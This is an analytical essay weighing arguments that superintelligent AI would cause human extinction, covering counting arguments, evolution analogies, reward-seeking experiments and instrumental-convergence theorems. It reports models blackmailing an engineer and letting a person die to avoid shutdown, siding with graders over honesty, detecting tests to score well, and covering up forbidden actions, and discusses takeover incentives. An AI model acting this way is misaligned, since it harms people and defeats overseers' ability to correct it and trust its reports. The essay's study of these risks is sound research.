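One counting argument, summarized in the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that only a tiny fraction of the vast number of goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to think training selects one of those goals, we should expect the superintelligence to end up with some other goal.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apply this reasoning to friendly chatbots in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known statement of the case for expecting extinction. They say that many possible goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice in some situations, but they think most of those goals would not have "good (or even survivable) results" if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote this passage in *Unfalsifiable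 stories of doom*, a hostile reply to the book. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise lists among its main claims that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and it concludes that we should expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like present methods.

Suppose a million different goals would all earn a model top marks in training, and only ten of them would lead it to spare humanity. Counting gives a safe outcome a probability of 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. But this assumes that training is equally likely to produce each goal. In general,

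P(safe) = Σ p(g), summing over every safe goal g,

where p(g) is the probability that training produces g. If each safe goal is 100,000 times as likely as each unsafe one, a safe outcome has a probability of about one half, although the numbers of goals are the same as before. So we have to know something about p, and counting goals can't tell us that.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show how badly the equal-probability assumption can fail. They criticize a version of the argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. They show that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that neural networks can't learn to add.

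Researchers trained a network on just 992 problems that involved adding numbers with up to four digits. Networks trained this way learn to answer problems they haven't seen. If we predicted what they would learn by counting the possible mappings from pairs of numbers to answers, we would expect them to fail. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 mappings, a number with more than 430 million digits. Almost all of the mappings that get the 992 problems right give nonsense for the others.

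Belrose and Pope argue that networks can implement the bad mappings, citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues. The researchers deliberately searched for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They found many, often with parameters close to those of good networks. Ordinary training instead produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

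Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The rule's answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide goals into those that protect humans and those that don't, each group gets a probability of one half. But if we count a separate goal for every possible size of paperclip, the same rule makes human survival look very unlikely.

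This is a convincing objection to the strict counting argument. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, that there seem to be lots of ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that there also seemed to be lots of ways for a network to memorize its training data and learn nothing general. This reply is less decisive, because many older systems did memorize their data, and engineers put a good deal of work into preventing it. Also, the new addition problems resemble the old ones and have definite right answers, but two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training may lead to different behaviour only in a situation that training never included, such as having the power to overrule everybody.

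In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, but hardly one picked at random from all possible goals, since running right had always led to the coin during training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of failure more systematically. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents pursued in the new environments. If this holds for larger systems, a machine's training history is evidence about its goals, and the counting argument leaves that evidence out. But a feature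 that is salient to the machine may not be the one its designers care about.

Belrose and Pope go further and deny that a trained network has a true goal hidden behind its behaviour. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, saying that an AI has a goal only summarizes patterns in what it does. They argue that training tends to produce a network in which goals and planning are intertwined, rather than a planner with a separate component for goals, because a planner that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one.

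They also doubt that a goal inside a machine would have to govern its behavior. In their example, a hospital program uses a language model to generate surgical plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given more and more plans to choose from, the program ends up exploiting quirks of the second network rather than blackmailing lawyers. It picks plans such as cleaning the operating theatre over and over and never operating.

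The hospital program would be useless, but it wouldn't be plotting anything. It is barely an agent, though, and a system that makes plans, checks the results and tries again might do better at reaching its target. Goal reductionism doesn't remove the danger either. If a machine reliably takes whatever steps lead to more paperclips, people in its way are in the same danger whether the goal is a hidden cause of its behaviour or a summary of it. Belrose and Pope concede that nobody knows which of a model's learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike its training.

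### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with natural selection as well as on the number of possible goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet few people make that their aim in life. People want sweet food, which once helped their ancestors survive, and they have invented ice cream. An observer who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have struggled to predict ice cream, or the peacock's tail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to have equally unpredictable results, and they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained.

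Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, object that natural selection has much cruder control than gradient descent. Selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. They think AI training is better compared to learning in a human brain. If a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict with some confidence that the child will consider it immoral too.

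Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* that natural selection could not make our ancestors want genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, was trained on billions of pages by people arguing about what is good and bad, and it can already play both good and bad characters. Training can therefore draw on ideas of honesty or kindness that the model already has.

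These objections make the analogy a poor basis for near-certainty, but they don't show that training will succeed. Unlike a language model, a child is born with a brain that evolved for living with other people. Kindness is also only one of the concepts a model learns from its training text, along with what a grader is and what graders tend to like. A model that aimed to please the grader would also do well in training.

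Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the book offers almost no evidence. Its central chapter on why AIs would go wrong relies on a dialogue between aliens and a story about an invented company. The online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares interpret these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and that no behaviour could disprove the theory if bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour is dismissed as acting.

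Carlsmith makes a milder version of this point, arguing that people who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved bizarrely in 2023 should become less worried each time a new chatbot does not behave that way.

It is fair to demand that the theory make some predictions about existing systems. But a commenter on the reply thought the dispute over alien motives was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent might also be disastrous, for ordinary selfish reasons. The commenter is right as far as the elimination argument is concerned, because a model whose faults all came from human writing could still end up with goals that gave human survival no weight.

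### Blackmail and good advice

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published tests in which a model working as an office assistant at a fictional company learned that the company was about to shut it down and replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers often blackmailed the engineer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials in one version. In a more extreme fictional scenario, some models let a person die to avoid replacement.

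The models may not have come to value survival for its own sake. The test instructions gave one of them the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that it could no longer do so if it were decommissioned. Bostrom expected an agent with almost any final goal to make this inference. However, the experimenters had supplied the goal and arranged the story so that blackmail was a tempting way to avoid being decommissioned.

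Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report how Anthropic tried to fix this. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the tests |
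|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar cases, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of cases with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the last row's examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the model never practises resisting temptation itself. Yet 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

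The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, so it mostly made the problem harder to see.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original blackmail came mainly from pretraining. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, and they suggest that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs usually found in such stories. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to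 teach harmlessness.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks a goal more or less at random from all those that fit. If it did, we would have no reason to expect that training a model on advice about a copyright dispute would make it less likely to blackmail an engineer. Something the model learned from the advice carried over to a very different situation, in the direction the trainers wanted.

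More recent experience at the same company is less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

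The two reports are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to particular tests with 2025 models, but they say they don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Developers have since trained models on many more tasks that involve long periods of independent work, which create more opportunities for training to reward cheating.

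### Siding with the grader

Rewards of this kind might teach a model to seek the grader's approval. This is hard to detect, because a model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. Working at OpenAI and the safety company Apollo Research, they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Then both faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The effect of the grader is the difference between two rates:

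P(breaks promise | grader rewards finishing) − P(breaks promise | grader rewards honesty).

The difference between the two rates will be negative if the model acts only on what the leadership wants, and positive if it follows the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The rates were 40% and 24% for an early version, a difference of 16 percentage points, and 87% and 9% for a late version, a difference of 78 points. The late model's written reasoning often made its choice explicit.

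Højmark and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend in 14 sets of coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. The researchers also looked at a copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that another group had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating copy.

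*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes cheating from caring about the grader. An AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It exploited the scoring without knowing there was a grader. A coding model, by contrast, might decide not to cheat because a grader would probably notice. It would then work honestly only as long as it expected somebody to check.

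The o3 versions in this study had not yet had safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that people used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but it may not always do so.

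Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework that breaks down the pressures making a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favour strategies that work on every kind of task. If 1,000 kinds of task come up equally often, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in one attempt out of 1,000, whereas working out what the grader will reward can earn one in every attempt. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simpler toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make thinking about reward dominant, even if the model is very unlikely to think about it at first.

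Variety seems to have helped in Kutasov and colleagues' work, where adding more varied safety tasks made models improve faster. Like following the grader, behaving decently works on every task, provided that graders always reward it. The two strategies get different scores only when a grader rewards something its designers didn't want, and then following the grader scores higher. Each such grading mistake therefore pushes the model slightly away from the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like an effort to score well.

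This matters to the elimination argument because a machine that wanted only a high score would be indifferent to human survival, as the argument requires. A high score is also a more plausible example than paperclips of an unintended goal that training might produce. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a system might eventually try to seize control of the process that rewards it, though none of their models attempted anything so ambitious. Their measurements also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

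### From present models to a superintelligence

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those that an average human would reach. But he is still very worried about future models.

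Whether good behaviour today should reassure us depends on how a model with bad goals would behave in the same circumstances. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is safe after a test = odds before × P(behaves well | safe) / P(behaves well | unsafe).

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model always behaves well. If an unsafe model would behave well in only half of all tests, then passing ten independent tests raises the odds that the model is safe to 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. But if an unsafe model would behave well in every test because it detected that it was being tested, the odds stay even no matter how many tests the model passes.

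The reassuring calculation is closer to the truth for the models of 2025. Tests easily detect bad behavior in a model that blackmails an engineer in 96% of trials. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting all chatbots of secret hostility to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison everyone. Either suspicion could be true, but neither is worth believing without specific evidence.

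The comparison becomes less reassuring as models improve. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized an experiment as a test and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, which makes it more difficult to find out why they behaved well. A superintelligence would presumably recognize tests better than these models, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about its goals. Researchers would also need to examine its internal workings or, as Højmark and colleagues did, change what it believes about who is watching and see whether its behaviour changes.

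Yudkowsky and Soares add that the most important test can't be repeated, because an AI's makers can correct their mistakes only until it is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They say that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but too weak to take over the world, and that AI systems will also pass through a long middle stage in which people can notice and fix problems. OpenAI made its models far more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

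A long middle stage would help. But people can only fix the problems they notice, and if they train against every lapse they see, a model that follows its grader will learn what graders look for. The failed fix in *Teaching Claude Why* is a small example. It improved the test score but left the wider problem in place.

Bad behaviour in tests is also limited evidence. The blackmail results show that a trained system can reason from an assigned goal to harming someone who stands in its way. How often a superintelligence would do this is unclear, because nobody knows whether its makers would train it by similar methods or how those methods work at that scale. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about scale.

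### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

The argument from strange goals to extinction also depends on a step that no experiment on current models tests directly. Carlsmith reconstructs the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as follows:

1. AIs built by anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most will be a world that is practically worthless by human standards.
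3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and get what it wants most.
4. So if we build superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a practically worthless world.

He isn't sure about the first premise because of his objections to the analogy with evolution. His larger objection is that strange motives don't imply doom, at least without further argument.

The second premise is about the world an AI would choose if it could have anything. People seldom judge one another by this standard. Few of us know what our bank manager would do with unlimited power over the universe, and the answer might alarm us. We still trust the manager with our savings because bank managers mostly don't steal, even when they would like the money. An AI could likewise prefer a world that seemed pointless to us and still have a firm aversion to killing people or seizing power. As long as that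 aversion held, the people around it would be safe.

Human-like motives don't guarantee good behavior, since dictators have them too. A model that has learned human characters from writing can play a murderer as well as a nurse, and Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail by saying that their model fell into a familiar but harmful role.

A superintelligence might spare humans without sharing most of their tastes or wanting the same future. It would need a motive that reliably kept it from killing or overpowering people, even when that would serve its other goals and nobody could stop it. Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough is a separate question. Giving a machine such a motive is easier than giving it all human values, because the motive has to settle only one kind of choice. But it has to settle that choice correctly in circumstances that no training example can reproduce,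 even when the machine's other goals favor an exception.

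## Why would most goals lead an agent to seek resources and control?

The third premise of the elimination argument is that an AI would usually have something to gain by overpowering people, because resources and freedom from interference serve most of the goals that give human survival no weight. Without that incentive, it would hardly need a firm aversion to doing so. If the premise is true, we can predict part of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its ultimate goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a driver, since almost all drivers have to stop for fuel, wherever they are going.

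### Survival, technology and resources

In two papers from 2008, Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people can sometimes resist through willpower. His example is tax returns, which people fill out to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

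Survival is the simplest case. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot therefore has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it doesn't care about existing. That reason depends on its goal, so a robot that wanted coffee only in the next five minutes would have no reason to stop somebody switching it off in ten. Agents have a similar instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change.

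Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same time, materials and energy. But it takes effort to develop and learn, and what counts as better depends on who is judging. Bostrom gives the example of the Luddites, handloom weavers who may have had good reasons to oppose mechanized looms even though the looms made cloth more efficiently. More intelligence isn't always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom thinks an AI with large ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would have a very strong reason to improve itself.

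Resources are useful to almost any agent with advanced technology, because the agent could turn the same matter and energy into computers, factories, living things or paperclips. Bostrom thinks that even a machine without the common human desire to impress others would have reason to seek more than the computing power it needs to run itself. It could use more resources to think faster, run for longer, keep backup copies and build defences, and these projects could easily consume more than one planet.

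Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence would prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because a rival could take resources from it or even destroy it. If humans could build another one, the first would face a deadline it didn't control and might act before it was ready. Several superintelligences that had agreed how to divide everything would still have this motive, because none would want to give up a share to a newcomer.

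### Cheap expansion

Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, because doing so would take so little effort. It would need to build and launch only one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that can repair and copy itself. If every probe built two more, the 37th generation would have 2³⁷ members, about 137 billion, which is comparable to the number of stars in the Milky Way.

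The superintelligence could use the material the probes found to build defences around its home planet and computers to work out better ways of using the planet. Adding a millionth layer of defence would take almost no effort, though it might provide almost no extra protection.

An impatient agent could still have reason to expand. Suppose each additional year of delay makes a gain or loss matter 10% less to the agent. A gain in 100 years then matters only about 1/38,000 as much as the same gain now. But if the agent also has to give something up for that gain in about 100 years, that loss shrinks by the same factor. If the gain is 3 and the loss is 2, expansion is still worthwhile, since 3 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ is greater than 2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰.

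Bostrom limits this argument to a superintelligence without serious rivals. An agent that lacked the technology might find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that started late might find that others had already claimed everything within reach. He admits that we don't fully understand what a superintelligence would do if it was unsure whether it had powerful rivals. But for an agent with the technology and no competitors, his argument is strong, and it applies to many goals that sound modest.

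### A fork in the road

A toy model gives a first answer to how many goals favour keeping one's options open, which examples like these can't show. An agent comes to a fork. The left path ends in state A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose state B, C or D. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value it gives each state independently and at random, say between 0 and 1.

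The agent will take whichever path leads to the state it values most. Since each of the four is equally likely to come out on top,

P(right) = P(the best state is B, C or D) = 3/4.

If the right path led to n states, the probability would be n/(n + 1). With 99 states, it would be 99%. The state the agent wants is more likely to be on the path that leads to more states, so the agent will tend to take that path even if it doesn't like freedom or power.

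If A is the state of being switched off, the model seems to show that agents with most goals would rather stay on. But this depends on how we drew the values. If B, C and D were three shades of paint on the same wall, most agents would give them nearly the same value, so the three would in effect count as one state and the probability of going right would fall to about one half. The model also assumes that nobody has influenced the agent's goal. If its designers trained it so that A was its favourite 90% of the time, it would go right only 10% of the time, however many states were on the right.

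### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent moves between states by taking actions, whose results may depend partly on chance, and every state has a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. A reward one step from now counts γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the agent's patience.

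To make claims about "most" goals without assuming that every goal is equally likely, Turner and colleagues took one goal at a time and rearranged its rewards. Suppose an agent at our fork gets a reward of 10 in A, 3 in B, 2 in C and 1 in D, so it goes left. There are 24 ways to distribute these four rewards among the four states. The reward of 10 is in A in 6 of them and in B, C or D in the other 18. So the agent would go right under three quarters of the rearrangements, even though it goes left under the original goal.

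The general proof covers cases where the right path offers a copy of everything on the left, with different states in the same arrangement, and possibly more. If a goal favours left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies produces a goal that favours right. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so no two goals can turn into the same one. Therefore, among all the ways to rearrange a goal's rewards across the states, those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

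Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state s, as the average reward an agent could go on to earn from there across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward, discounted for time, that an optimal agent would earn starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change its current state. E is the average over goals, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Being switched off for good has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A room with two spots, either of which the agent can stay in forever, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

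Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, most rearrangements of its goal make it optimal to end up in a different state, provided there are enough other states where it can stay. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to the outcomes favour staying alive, though few resemble the usual score.

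Turner and colleagues discuss important limits to the theorem. It applies to optimal policies in finite worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. It also counts all the rearrangements of a goal equally, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues think it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways. They conjecture, but have not proved, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem therefore supports the third premise's claim about resisting interference better than its claim about resources.

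### When more options don't help

Even in these models, the choice that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives a case in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of random goals.

Suppose two roads lead towards three towns. The north road goes to a junction from which you can reach any of the towns, and the north-east road goes straight to two of them. The junction gives you more options. If each town's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the best of two. But the junction is a detour unless you are going to the third town, so the north-east road is the more direct route to the best town two times in three.

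The philosopher Tarsney asks what remains true if we assume as little as possible about an agent's goals. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a random goal. He assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes doesn't change how probable a goal is, that every pattern of values is possible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He measures the agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

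Tarsney proves that if one position gives an agent all the lotteries that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries expand the set in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards what it likes, it will almost certainly choose that position. Survival is usually a case of this kind, because a destroyed agent is stuck with one lottery, which a living agent could normally also get by doing nothing. More money, energy or computing power might also expand the set in every direction, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

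These results may look trivial because, as Gallow warned in *Instrumental Divergence*, if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and we learn nothing about what an AI will do. Tarsney replies that his definition doesn't depend on the agent's particular ends. His results also imply that an agent may accept some risk or give something up to get more power, and they explain why things as different as survival and information are useful.

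But real choices usually involve giving up some options to get others, and then the results are less helpful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another position it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives a value of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. An agent that is hard to please gives a value of 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest. The best expected value that each can get is:

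| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants a veto, and the second wants to promote its favourite. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer, so we need to know something about their goals.

An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would escape this problem, because it could block or promote outcomes as it liked. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a much better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than to agents in a crowded world like ours, where grabbing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. The elimination argument is about the first kind of agent, so his result helps that argument.

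Even so, an agent must weigh the chance of failure. Let p be the probability that an attempt to take over fails. The agent will try only if

(1 − p) × U(success) + p × U(failure) > U(not trying).

If an agent values gaining power at 0.9, failing at 0 and not trying at 0.6, it will try as long as the chance of failure is below one third. If not trying is worth 0.899, it will try only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 900. So the agent's incentive to seek power depends on how well it can do without power, as well as on how much it could do with it.

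### From using power to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says the argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

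This is a good objection to the claim that intelligent agents in general would take over. It is a weaker objection to the elimination argument, whose third premise is only about goals that give human survival no weight. Someone who cared only about model trains and could rob the bank without being caught would have much less reason to leave the money alone. Thorstad's example shows that the argument depends heavily on premise 2, the claim that real systems may well end up with such goals.

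He also doubts that Turner and colleagues' theorem supports even the step from goals to takeover. An agent that resists shutdown will be hard to stop if it is already trying to disempower people, but its resistance doesn't show that it will try. It might defend itself without taking over, unless taking over is the only way to be safe.

Thorstad draws on Gallow's work to argue that an agent can like keeping its options open without wanting to control everything. Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to prefer having more options, but he points out that disempowering humans could remove some, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also prefer a road with three doors to a road with one without wanting to guard all three doors as well as possible. Gallow concludes that we can't show that agents will seek power in a troubling way without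 assuming more about what they want.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If we add a third path to our fork that leads to a Dreamland with 96 states, there will be 100 end states, and a random agent will choose Dreamland 96% of the time. Either we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but it implies that counting states is not a reliable way to predict what an agent would do.

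This is a convincing objection to counting alone. A defender can reply that the world outside Dreamland contains differences that matter for many goals, such as whether a planet is covered with forests or factories. That is plausible for a machine whose goal is to acquire paperclips or computing power. It is also the kind of assumption about goals that Gallow and Thorstad say the argument needs.

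Thorstad's last objection is about rearranging goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a man who preferred to rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder as options would create many more wicked rearrangements without making him any more likely to have turned out wicked. Likewise, we can't infer how likely an AI's training is to produce a goal that favours disaster by counting the possible goals that do.

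Thorstad is right about this, as Belrose and Pope were about counting arguments, but he is more optimistic about real systems than his argument justifies. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize the expected answer, but it is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do if it could act on its goal.

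Tarsney also mentions Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) makes the broader complaint that people have used the concept too vaguely to make real predictions with it, and quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". That is a fair warning against treating the thesis as a forecast, but the conditional claim is clear enough to use: if more resources would help an agent achieve its goal, and it can get them without giving up or risking much, it has a reason to get them.

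### Agents that want only so much

Giving an agent a small goal might not avoid the problem, because the agent can still have reason to keep acting after it reaches the goal. Bostrom considers an expected-utility maximizer whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has made exactly 32 and that they all meet the specifications, so it checks them, then checks again in case it made a mistake the first time.

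Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to having 32 good paperclips and 0 to anything else. It is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, and another test (with repairs if necessary) would raise this to 99.99999%. The expected gain is only 0.0000009, but if testing has no downside and no other action would gain more, the agent will run the test. It will then run another, and collect more resources to keep testing.

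The condition that testing is free matters. If each test used up even 0.000001 units of value, the agent would stop, because it would expect to gain only 0.0000009 from the test. It also wouldn't have much reason to seize the world's computers to do more checking. Its remaining doubt is one in a million, so perfect certainty would be worth only 0.000001 to it, and a takeover would be a mistake if it added more than about a one-in-a-million risk of somebody destroying the paperclips. But leaving people alone is also risky, since one of them might throw a paperclip away. If the agent were so powerful that a takeover was the safer choice, its small goal would not protect people.

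The value an agent gets from its goal can also have an upper limit that the agent never reaches. If n paperclips are worth 1 − (1/2)ⁿ to an agent, each additional paperclip adds some value, but the total always stays below 1. Once the agent had a hundred paperclips, it would accept very little risk to get another, but it would still take any resources it could get without risk.

A satisficer, which stops looking once an outcome is good enough, seems safer than a maximizer but might not stay harmless, as Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If it was content with a 99% chance of having 32 paperclips, it could make them and stop. But it could also build a maximizer to get that result, and this might be the plan that takes the least effort. Or it could rewrite its own code to become a maximizer.

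The argument shows only that a satisficer *may* build a maximizer. Bending 32 pieces of wire would also be good enough, as would countless other plans. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers them, or on some further preference. For an easy task, it would probably consider a harmless plan first. If the task were to cure ageing, building a more capable helper might well be the first plan that worked. Designers who wanted a reliable satisficer would therefore have to restrict the plans it could use as well as the amount it aimed for.

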